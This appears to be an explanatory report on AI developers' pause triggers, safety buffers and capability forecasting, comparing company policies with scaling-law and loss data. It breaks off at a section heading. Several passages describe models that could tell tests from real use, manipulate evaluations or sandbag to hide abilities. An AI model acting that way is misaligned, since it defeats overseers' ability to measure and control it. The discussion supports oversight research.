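# Can gains in AI capability be predicted early enough to trigger a pause?

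## How is a pause trigger with a safety buffer meant to work?

Several companies that build the most capable AI models have published policies under which they would stop training a model, or hold back its release, once it came near a dangerous ability. A pause trigger is the condition, fixed in advance, that sets off such a stop. Anthropic (2023) published the first of these policies, which it called a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed three months later, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

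A pause trigger has to fire before the model reaches the level of ability its developer considers dangerous, because testing takes weeks, models keep improving in the meantime, and good safeguards take even longer to build. Either the developer must predict the next gain in ability well enough to stop before it, or the gain must be smaller than the buffer between the trigger and the dangerous level. The evidence is mixed on how far either condition holds.

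### The terms

A large language model acquires most of its general knowledge in pretraining, when the developer adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, so that the model predicts the next piece of text in a vast collection as well as it can. The pretraining loss, also called cross-entropy, is the model's average prediction error on text kept out of the training data. Post-training follows and is chiefly reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards correct answers or finished tasks. Post-training can raise ability considerably without changing the pretraining loss, as can measures that involve no training, such as better instructions or access to software tools.

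Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Effective compute also accounts for better algorithms, which get more out of the same calculation, so it allows a fairer comparison between models from different years. Anthropic defined it as roughly the compute that a model would have taken to train if techniques had not improved, and proposed to track it through measures such as cross-entropy loss on a test set. If a new method lets a company match last year's model with half the calculation, the same amount of training compute now gives twice the effective compute. A year later, the October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* defined it more directly in terms of tasks. Under that definition, a K-fold rise in effective compute means an improvement on relevant tasks equal to what K times the training compute would have given the older model. Anthropic added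 that the concept was fairly new and that the company might replace it.

A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous ability at which a developer has promised to strengthen safeguards or stop. One of Anthropic's thresholds from 2024, for example, is the ability to help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The safety buffer is the gap between the capability level at which the trigger fires and that threshold. Lead time is how long it takes to get from the trigger to the threshold, so if progress is twice as fast, the same buffer gives half the lead time.

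### Why the trigger watches abilities

A pause trigger based on signs of misalignment, meaning that a model's aims have gone wrong, could fail because those signs may never appear. A model with aims its developer did not intend could behave well during a test if it could tell the test from ordinary use. Anthropic raised a version of this worry in 2023 about models two safety levels above those it then had. By July 2026, in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company declined to guarantee its protections against sabotage by AI systems, partly because AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

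The simplest argument that a model is safe is that it lacks the ability to cause harm, which holds whatever the model's aims. Developers rely on this argument while they can. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes "lack of autonomous capability" among the claims that could show a misaligned model to be harmless, and Anthropic expects the case against sabotage to rest heavily on limits of ability at first. Once a model gains the ability, the developer has to argue from monitoring, from restrictions on what the model can access, or from evidence about its aims, and a capable model could make that evidence unreliable. This is the reason for pausing before the model gains the ability, while the simpler argument still holds.

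The risk of people misusing a model supports the same conclusion. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who steals a model's weights can train the refusals away. In 2023, Anthropic therefore counted a model as dangerous if it already had a dangerous ability or could gain it through post-training costing less than 1% of the original training. It judged that refusals would almost certainly not survive that much post-training. Tests therefore can't treat a refusal as evidence of safety and have to measure what the model knows.

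The argument for watching a model's abilities is that they are harder to hide than its aims, but they are still hard to measure. A test can miss an ability because the testers wrote poor instructions, gave the model too few tools or skipped a round of training that an attacker would have done. The difference between what a test draws out of a model and what the model can do with better prompting, tools or further training is called the elicitation gap. A model might also hide an ability by underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI plans to respond to sandbagging by either using a testing method that overcomes it or making a deliberately high estimate of what the model can do.

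### The condition for stopping in time

For the stop to come in time, the buffer has to cover everything that can happen between one test and the moment when a response takes hold, and on top of that the errors in measuring and predicting. As a formula:

**buffer ≥ growth rate × (time between tests + time to respond) + elicitation gap + forecast error**

The condition combines quantities that the companies' policies mostly treat separately. Its terms can be added only if they share a unit, and a convenient one is the order of magnitude, or factor of ten, of effective compute. Multiplication then becomes addition, so a sixfold rise adds log₁₀ 6, or about 0.78 of an order of magnitude, and a fourfold rise adds about 0.60.

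The buffer covers the time between tests because, in the worst case, a model scores just below the trigger and then improves for a whole interval before anyone tests it again. The time to respond includes running the tests, interpreting the results and, if safeguards are missing, either halting the work or putting them in place. The buffer also includes the whole elicitation gap, since a model that tests below the trigger may already be above it. The allowance for forecast error covers the chance that progress is faster than assumed, and the chance that a dangerous ability rises more steeply than effective compute would suggest.

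Suppose, for illustration, that effective compute at the frontier grows tenfold a year, and that the developer tests every three months and needs three more months to respond. Over those six months, effective compute grows by 0.5 orders of magnitude. If the elicitation gap is equivalent to a doubling of compute (0.30 orders of magnitude) and the forecast error is a factor of 1.5 (0.18), adding the three gives a minimum buffer of 0.98 orders of magnitude, or roughly 9.5-fold. If growth speeds up to a hundredfold a year and nothing else changes, the minimum rises to about thirtyfold. A sixfold buffer would give a little over nine months of lead time at the slower rate and less than five at the faster.

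A developer can reduce some of this guesswork by spacing its tests by effective compute instead of by time. If it tests at every fourfold increase, effective compute can grow by at most a factor of four between tests, however fast it grows. But this only limits gains that effective compute captures. Post-training and better tools may improve the model while barely changing the measure, so the developer still has to test for those gains at regular time intervals.

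A pause at the trigger stops the training run, but outsiders can keep finding better ways to use a model that the company has already released or that someone has stolen. The elicitation gap may therefore turn into actual ability during the pause.

The formula allows a developer to choose a very large buffer, but a trigger set far below the threshold will halt models that pose no danger. A company that has stopped several times unnecessarily will be tempted to move the trigger. Developers are therefore always under pressure to keep the buffer small, so it is useful to know how small each term in the formula really is.

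### The first policies, 2023 and 2024

Anthropic's first policy came closest to using the formula. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASL), named after laboratory biosafety levels for dangerous organisms, and placed the models of the time at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded half the time on a list of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. Anthropic committed to pausing whenever it became able to build stronger models before it could meet the safety requirements for them, and to managing its finances so that it could afford the pause.

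Anthropic acknowledged that it might overshoot, because developers train models in discrete sizes, testing a half-trained model is laborious, and serious tests may need their own fine-tuning. Its remedy was to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during a training run, and to set the tests to trigger about sixfold below the level of real concern. It explained that it chose six because six is larger than four, so training could continue safely while the tests ran. In the formula, the interval between tests uses up 0.60 of the 0.78 available, leaving a factor of 1.5 to cover the response, the elicitation gap and the forecast error together. A later section discusses whether that could be enough. Anthropic also set a limit of three months between tests, to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

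The policy also set out what Anthropic would do if a test triggered. If the safeguards for the next level already existed, training would continue under them. If not, the company would pause and check whether the test had been too cautious. If it had, Anthropic would write a new test and revise the policy before resuming. If the model really was close to the next level, training would wait for the safeguards. If the model had already passed that level, the company would immediately lock down the weights, and its leadership would meet to decide whether to delete them. Before each training run, staff would forecast the model's abilities, including how likely it was to reach the next level, but these forecasts were only meant to inform executives and the board and were not binding. For higher levels, Anthropic thought it might need tests at every doubling, or a wider buffer to allow for the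 pace of post-training.

OpenAI's framework, which came three months later, was meant to get its safety margin from forecasting rather than a stated buffer. OpenAI promised to test "as often as needed" to catch any non-trivial change, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. The framework graded risk in four categories, among them cybersecurity and model autonomy, as low, medium, high or critical. A model could be deployed only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and development could continue only if that risk was high or lower. These limits applied when a model reached a level or when OpenAI forecast that it would. OpenAI said it needed the lead time because measures such as hardening security against theft take long to put in place. It planned to study how dangerous abilities grow with scale to give itself early warning.

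In one of its worked examples, staff discover a much more effective way of prompting a model. They redo their scaling estimates with it and predict that cybersecurity risk will reach the critical level within six months, once a new model finishes training. They report this on a fast track, the chief executive agrees, and training of the new model stops until safeguards are in place that would bring the risk back down to high. Nobody in the example has yet seen a critical ability in any model. The prediction alone triggers the pause, so there is plenty of lead time if the prediction is good but none if the forecasters miss the jump. The surprise in this example comes from prompting rather than additional training.

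Google DeepMind also combined regular testing with a safety buffer. In its May 2024 framework, it aimed to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It intended its "early warning evaluations" to leave an adequate buffer below its thresholds, which it called critical capability levels, to cover the gap between rounds of testing. It gave no figure for the buffer. Because Anthropic tested at every fourfold increase, DeepMind would have needed a larger buffer than Anthropic's sixfold one to provide the same protection.

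Another proposal measures the buffer in risk instead of ability. *Responsible Scaling*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggests that companies set their ASL-3 threshold two orders of magnitude of risk below their ASL-4 threshold. If a company put ASL-4 at a risk of one in ten thousand before safeguards, ASL-3 would begin at one in a million. This has the advantage of tying the thresholds directly to harm. But no test measures the probability of a catastrophe, so the company would still have to translate the risk figure into something it could observe in a model.

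Anthropic abandoned its numerical buffer after thirteen months. The October 2024 version of its policy still required a test at every fourfold rise in effective compute, but lengthened the time limit from three months to six and replaced the sixfold buffer with a general duty to make "informal" forecasts of how test results would change before the next round. Anthropic later explained in the changelog of its current policy that the three-month limit had pushed teams to test frequently at the expense of thoroughness. It still regarded a buffer as a goal, but judged the science of testing not mature enough to predict its precise size with confidence. Without estimates of the elicitation gap and the forecast error, which are on the right-hand side of the formula, nobody can say how large the buffer should be.

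The 2024 text replaced the buffer with a shift in the burden of proof. Anthropic had to make a positive case that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold, even with post-training techniques that a moderately well-funded group could apply in the following months. Otherwise, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic conceded that the effect of such future techniques was very difficult to estimate, and it measured them in calendar time because it had no better metric. It was to finish testing and reach a decision within about a month. If a model was just short of a threshold, the company could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold step.

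These rules lasted until early 2026. The last version to contain them, the May 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), also described a pause during pretraining. If an existing model needed security measures that Anthropic did not yet have, the company would compare any new model in training with the existing one. Once the new model matched it in effective compute, Anthropic would pause the run until the security measures were ready. This trigger needs less prediction than the others because the company already has the dangerous model to compare against, but it does not prevent the company from developing that model in the first place.

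### What the current versions hold

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Version 3.0 separates what the company plans to do in any case from what it recommends to the whole industry, and no longer contains a unilateral promise to hold back until risk is acceptably low. In Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, Anthropic keeps that structure and says it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a risk threshold. The policy still has thresholds, including a revised one for AI systems that speed up AI research, but a developer is now supposed to argue case by case that its models are safe. Anthropic also publishes reports on its overall risks every three to six months. A model that it releases or uses internally can require an additional analysis if it poses significantly more risk than earlier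 ones.

Anthropic said it dropped the unilateral promise because of a collective action problem. The danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If one developer pauses while others continue with weaker protections, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier and to influence policy. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

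An appendix still contains some conditional promises. One applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is instead strong evidence that all competitors at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protections match theirs. In other cases it "would strongly consider" pausing.

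The main objection is that the new text leaves Anthropic free not to pause when rivals are close behind, which is when it has the most to lose by pausing and a promise to pause matters most. Anthropic also judges for itself whether the conditions hold, and it concedes that in many cases it will lack the information to tell. The collective-action argument, that a lone pause might achieve little, is a serious one, but any developer can make it, and if all of them do, nobody stops first. Anthropic seems to accept this, since it would prefer third parties to oversee all the relevant developers and decide which arguments for safety are adequate. The older promise, in the 2023 policy, also allowed for a substantial loosening in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling recklessly towards catastrophe.

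OpenAI's later documents keep a firmer commitment to stop but are less specific about when to check for danger. The 2025 framework sets two levels, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release. At Critical, OpenAI commits to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet the Critical standard. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

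OpenAI has replaced its rule about twofold rises in effective compute with tests tied to deployments, and it tests earlier in development where its forecasts justify that. It explained the change partly by progress in reasoning, which lets it produce better models more often and with less training. The change is sensible, because an interval measured in training compute is of little use when ability arrives with little training. But the change also leaves the first term of the formula without a fixed limit. OpenAI is more cautious about elicitation than it was in the previous version, and treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. If a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, provided that this does not meaningfully increase overall risk, that it publicly says it is doing so and that it stays more protective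 than the rival. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch, a site that follows the companies' safety practices, welcomed the clearer structure but objected that the sections on safeguards do not state how sure the company must be that the safeguards work, so that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

When Google DeepMind revised its framework in February 2025, it kept its early warning evaluations but replaced the sixfold and three-month intervals with regular testing. It now defined the alert threshold as the level from which a model might reach a critical capability before the next round of tests. This is the same requirement as the formula's, but without specified quantities.

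European law now requires developers to document margins and forecasts. The EU's AI Act obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and they can use a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Providers that sign its safety and security chapter commit to applying a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for gains in ability after the assessment, tests that fail to draw out what a model can do, and how accurate similar assessments have been. These roughly correspond to the growth term, the elicitation gap and the forecast error, but the Code doesn't prescribe a number for any of them.

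Signatories that sort risks into tiers must also estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest tier they have reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must state their assumptions. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, based a template framework mainly on the Code and included a section headed "Estimated timelines to higher tiers" (METR, 2025).

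OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* for these legal purposes in May 2026, while stating that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The company commits to "incorporate appropriate safety margins" but gives no figure. As an example, it says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. This rule guards against the elicitation gap, because doubts about a test count towards treating the model as over the threshold. It does less to guard against growth between tests, because it applies only once the company has doubts.

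A framework text hosted by METR, for developers whose models are still behind the frontier, uses forecasting more explicitly. The developer sets deliberately low threshold scores on general and hazard-related tests. It then fits scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it, and uses them to forecast how much training compute its models would need to exceed the thresholds. The developer would then know how far it is from the trigger before starting a run, provided that scores follow compute closely enough for the fitted curve to hold beyond the models it has already trained.

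## Does a forecast of training loss tell a developer what a model will be able to do?

Fitted scaling curves work best for predicting pretraining loss, which developers have forecast from models thousands of times smaller than the one they were about to train. To trigger a pause, a developer must also predict from that loss what the model will be able to do, and the evidence that this is possible is much weaker. In figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026, some models with almost the same loss differ in ability by more than a year of progress.

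### The scaling law for loss

At each point in the test text, the model gives some probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A model that gives the right token a probability of one half scores 0.69 on it, and one that gives it a quarter scores 1.39, so lower is better. OpenAI calls the same quantity log-perplexity.

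When a developer trains larger and larger models by the same method, the loss tends to follow a smooth curve:

**L(C) = L∞ + a × C^(−b)**

Here C is the training compute, and L∞ is the floor, meaning the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. The floor exists because some text is unpredictable, such as the name a programmer will pick for a variable. The constant a sets how far above the floor small models start, and the exponent b sets how quickly the gap closes. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the remaining gap by the same factor, 10^(−b).

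Suppose a developer trains three small models with 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² operations and measures losses of 1.50, 1.30 and 1.14. The loss falls by 0.20 and then by 0.16, so each tenfold step leaves 80% of the gap between the loss and its floor, which makes b about 0.097. The first drop of 0.20 was therefore a fifth of the initial gap, so that gap was 1.00 and the floor is 0.50. The largest model is 0.64 above the floor. Three more tenfold steps, to 10²⁵ operations, shrink the gap to 0.64 × 0.8³, or about 0.33, which gives a forecast loss of 0.83. A developer who ignored the floor and repeated the last percentage improvement at each step would forecast 0.77.

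Long extrapolations are sensitive to small errors. If the middle run had come out at 1.305 instead of 1.300, the same calculation would put the floor at 0.23 and the forecast at 0.78. Developers therefore fit the curve to more than three runs and keep the method as constant as they can.

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss this way and described the result in the model's 2023 technical report. It fitted a curve of this form to models trained with the same method and at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using any partial results from that run. The forecast came very close to the final loss on internal code that OpenAI had kept out of the training data.

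The forecast covered a ten-thousandfold increase in compute, far more than the sixfold buffer in Anthropic's first policy. If loss could stand in for ability, a developer could predict ability well beyond its buffer. But a single success that a company chose to publish is weak evidence about how often such forecasts fail. This one also depended on the small models using the same method as the large model.

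### The bend of 2026

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released loss figures for 13 of the company's base models (models as they stand after pretraining), from GPT-3.5 onward, all measured on a fixed dataset of OpenAI's own code. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) wanted developers to use this measure to compare models and to inform shared safety standards, including limits on loss. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Across these three models, the typical (geometric mean) probability given to the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

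In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (METR, 2026) fitted these figures with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. They left out OpenAI's newest, unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the bend and by about 0.156 a year after it, roughly seven times as fast. A drop in loss from 0.90 to 0.76 would take more than six years at the earlier rate but less than eleven months at the later one.

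The factor of seven is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR put the speed-up at four to ten times, depending on how it fitted the trend. Two joined lines have four adjustable numbers, and 13 models provide little data for estimating them.

The earlier line, a drop of 0.022 a year, also averages over very uneven progress. Loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and that steady improvement began with GPT-5.3. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model. A forecaster in 2025 would therefore have had little reason to rely on the average.

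There are several proposed explanations for the bend, and they have different consequences for forecasting. One possibility is that research has become faster, partly because AI systems now help with it. thezvi takes the data as further reason to think that progress is accelerating and will probably keep accelerating. If this is right, the slope could stay steep or get steeper, and forecasts based on earlier years will keep underestimating progress.

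A less dramatic possibility is that OpenAI's pretraining work was delayed and then arrived all at once. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, calls this the null hypothesis to beat. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together, and gw considers it common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. On this account, the company fixed its problems, applied two years of ordinary improvements, and then used computing power it had previously been unable to use. The dates fit because March is close to METR's bend, and gw estimates five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, enough time for a large training run.

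If gw is right, the slope should ease once OpenAI has worked through its backlog, perhaps to something like the long-run average. Loss fell by 0.23 in about four years, from GPT-3.5 at 0.99 to the model at 0.76, or a little under 0.06 a year. That is far below the recent rate but still more than twice METR's figure for the period before the bend.

The bend might also be partly an artefact of the measurement, a concern the philosopher Toby Ord has raised. thezvi doubts it but grants that it is possible, and OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of held-out data. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The new one has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to cut the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each harder to predict. If it made 10% fewer tokens, a model as good as one that used to score 0.90 would now score 1.00. Unless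 OpenAI corrected for this, the chart could be missing some real progress before 2026, which would make the bend look sharper than it was. But the tokenizer changed well before February 2026, so the change could not have produced the steep fall after that date.

Ord also objected that OpenAI measures loss on code, and that recent models train more heavily on code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested how much this matters on 19 open-weight models. He measured their loss on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection, all dating from after the models' training data ended. The three sets of results correlated strongly, and his conclusions changed little with the choice among them. This makes Ord's objection less worrying, although nobody outside OpenAI can run the same check on its models.

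Anthropic's data offer a partial test of all three explanations. On 4 December the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. It starts with Claude 1, from 2023, and ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, the last of them with sharply lower loss, according to the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, Techkoll reports, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was flat. The two companies use different datasets, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

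Neither a backlog at OpenAI nor an artefact in its dataset or tokenizer can explain a speed-up at Anthropic. The most plausible explanation is that pretraining got faster at frontier developers generally, and that OpenAI's idle years make its acceleration look larger than the general one. Nobody yet knows how much of the new pace will last.

### Why the capability scores did not bend too

If lower loss means a more capable model, a sudden fall in loss should also show up in test results. Researchers often summarise those results with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale that the research group Epoch AI built from many benchmarks. METR has its own index, the METR Capability Index. Both indices stayed on trend when OpenAI's loss fell suddenly below its trend line.

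In a research note of 5 December, three METR researchers proposed an explanation. As Techkoll summarises it, models also differ in how much they gain from using more output tokens to reason before they answer. Progress in that skill can raise benchmark results while the base model's loss barely changes. Both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so they reflect this progress as well as progress in the base model, whereas pretraining loss reflects only the latter. METR thinks the balance between the two has shifted over time in OpenAI's models, but it presents this as a hypothesis, in a format it reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

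If METR is right, reasoning may have raised the indices while pretraining stood still, with pretraining then taking over as the source of progress in 2026. The history of the ECI fits this reasonably well. In the comment thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024) observes that the slope of the ECI frontier roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models, and that OpenAI's models accounted for the change. OpenAI's loss was almost flat at that time. In 2026, loss fell faster but the index did not speed up. A developer watching only one of the two measures would have missed one of these changes.

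### A law in compute and a trend in time

The bend is consistent with the scaling law, because the law relates loss to compute for a given method and METR's lines show loss over calendar time. To predict loss at a given date, a forecaster also has to know how fast effective compute will grow, which the law doesn't predict.

In the worked example, the curve has a floor of 0.50, so a model at a loss of 0.90 has a gap of 0.40. If effective compute grows by g orders of magnitude in a year, the loss falls by 0.40 × (1 − 0.8^g). Growth of 0.25 orders of magnitude, or about 1.8-fold, lowers the loss by 0.022. Lowering it by 0.156 takes growth of 2.2 orders of magnitude, or about 160-fold. Both results come from the same curve and differ only because compute grows at different rates. The constants are invented, and others would give different growth rates, but a developer could still know its scaling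 law perfectly and be wrong by years about when a model will reach a given loss.

Raschka would like to see OpenAI's plot with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of dates, which would help separate the effects of more compute and better methods. If the recent models lay on an extension of the old curve, OpenAI would only have used more compute, whereas points below the curve would mean it had found a better method.

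Better methods seem to account for much of the gain in capability, at least at Anthropic. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in a post, reported by 机器之心, that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and in many cases far fewer. Outsiders had often assumed more. A forecaster who judged Anthropic's progress by estimating the size of its training runs would have been tracking the wrong quantity.

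Better data seem to have contributed more to pretraining progress than better model design. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of publicly known model recipes and public datasets, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed by as much as 12-fold, and better model design by as much as 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the combined reduction is as much as 44-fold over six years. Their largest runs used only 10¹⁹ operations, so these figures may not hold for frontier models.

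They also compared their models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss on a fixed text, because the models had been trained on different data. A model can predict a test text well because it is strong in general or because its training data resembled that text. This problem also affects any comparison of loss across several generations of models, including OpenAI's, and it is one reason to trust a forecast for models built with one method more than a trend across models built with many.

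When the method changes, the constants in the law can change too, so the developer has to fit the curve again with small runs of the new method. It can do this before it pays for the large run. The forecast is precise but comes late, because the developer can't fit the curve until the method exists. The warning then lasts about as long as it takes to prepare and complete the large run. The largest runs take three to four months, according to outside estimates that gw mentions.

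### Equal loss, unequal ability

Even a perfect forecast of loss would leave the question of what the model can do. Kaplan's reply included a comparison of loss with scores on a capability index of the same kind as the ECI, of which Anthropic keeps an internal version. The Japanese site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
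| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 140 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 0.002 in loss, about a month of progress at OpenAI's slow rate before 2026, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the index. Epoch estimates that the frontier rises 16.6 points a year, a figure Ivanov cites, so 22 points is about sixteen months of progress. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. o3 is a reasoning model, which OpenAI trained to work through a problem at length before answering. A developer who knew o3's loss in advance to three decimal places, and predicted its capability by comparing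 that loss with GPT-4o's, would have expected the two models to score about the same.

GPT-4.5 is the reverse case, with a loss 0.026 lower than o3's, equivalent to more than a year of progress at the old rate, but a score 12 points lower. The three Claude Sonnets' scores span 10 points with hardly any change in loss, so the mismatch isn't limited to OpenAI's models. Kaplan picked these few models to make a point, so they don't show how often loss is a poor guide to scores. But a pause trigger has to work for the exceptions too, including o3, which was a frontier model.

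Part of the reason is that post-training leaves the pretraining loss unchanged, and OpenAI acknowledges that writing out a chain of reasoning does not lower it either. Loss is also an average over many tokens, most of them irrelevant to any particular skill. Suppose a skill depends on one token in ten thousand, and a new model raises the probability of the correct token from 1% to 90%. The loss on that token falls by 4.5, but the average falls by only 0.00045, which is smaller than the gap between GPT-4o and o3. A dangerous ability could therefore appear without a visible change in the loss curve.

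A capable model can even have a very high loss. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z, and *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the same one. The model assigns zero probability to every word containing a Z, so its loss is infinite, though it might be able to do almost anything else. Nobody would build such a model except to evade a rule, but Kaplan also warns that less obvious choices in training and in the format of the test can change the loss.

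There is also a good case that loss does indicate what a model will be able to do. Kaplan himself calls loss an excellent research tool and says it can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Pachocki thinks most of what looks like separate techniques for separate abilities is really a way of harnessing the intelligence that comes from predicting text. Loss also keeps falling on the same scale, whereas benchmarks become too easy and drop out of use. Raschka finds it fascinating how well loss still tracks the performance that people notice in practice.

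Ivanov studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion weights. He used a simple linear formula to predict each model's ECI score from its release date and the loss of its base model. Together, these accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. That is a close fit for models from several developers, but because the formula also uses the release date, the result does not show that loss alone is enough to predict the scores.

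The date is a proxy for everything that improves outside pretraining. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so they would have improved about half as fast if loss had not changed. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' closed models. The jump from GPT-4o to o3 suggests that the share of progress that occurs at a fixed loss can sometimes be much larger.

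The formula predicts an overall score, but a capability threshold concerns a specific ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of the dangers of advanced AI, said of OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. OpenAI can now link its mathematical results to a loss of about 0.76 only because it has already seen those results. It forecasts that further transformative capabilities will come between about 0.70 and 0.68. Starting from 0.76, METR's recent slope would reach that range in roughly five or six months, and the older slope would reach it in about three years. OpenAI does not specify which capabilities these will be, and a developer would need to know that to decide whether they lie above or below a threshold.

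A developer can still make good use of a loss forecast if its post-training stays much the same from one model to the next. It then knows roughly how much stronger the next base model will be, and can treat that as the starting point for post-training. But post-training has not stayed the same. Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, find it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. In that case, a model could cross one of the most serious thresholds in the companies' policies without any improvement in pretraining loss.

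## Are sudden jumps in ability real, or produced by the way ability is measured?

Scores on a test can stay flat across a wide range of model sizes and then rise steeply, even while training loss falls smoothly. Researchers call abilities that appear this way emergent. If dangerous abilities are emergent, tests of smaller models could give no warning before a developer trains a model beyond the capability threshold. Many of the published jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual progress. But some changes look abrupt on continuous measures too, at least in small models.

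### The original claim

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They argue that such an ability therefore can't be predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' scores alone. Plotted against training compute, performance stays near the level of random guessing up to some critical scale and then rises well above that level.

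One example in "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" is an arithmetic test from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. It covers three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then did much better at about 2 × 10²² operations. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³, five times as much. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with around 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did far better.

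Flat scores across model sizes can mislead experts, as happened with Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, trained with about 3 × 10²³ operations, did no better than chance. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be at fault, and proposed training a different kind of model. Google later got above-chance results by training PaLM, a model of the same general kind, with about eight times as much compute (2.5 × 10²⁴ operations).

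Wei and colleagues thought these critical scales could change, and that better training data, for instance, could lower them. They also saw the main weakness in their evidence, which is that a test that accepts only exactly correct answers can make many small improvements look like a single sudden one. They considered this effect "at best an incomplete explanation" of the jumps, because they also found them on classification tasks, where the model only has to pick from a few options.

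### How all-or-nothing scoring makes a jump

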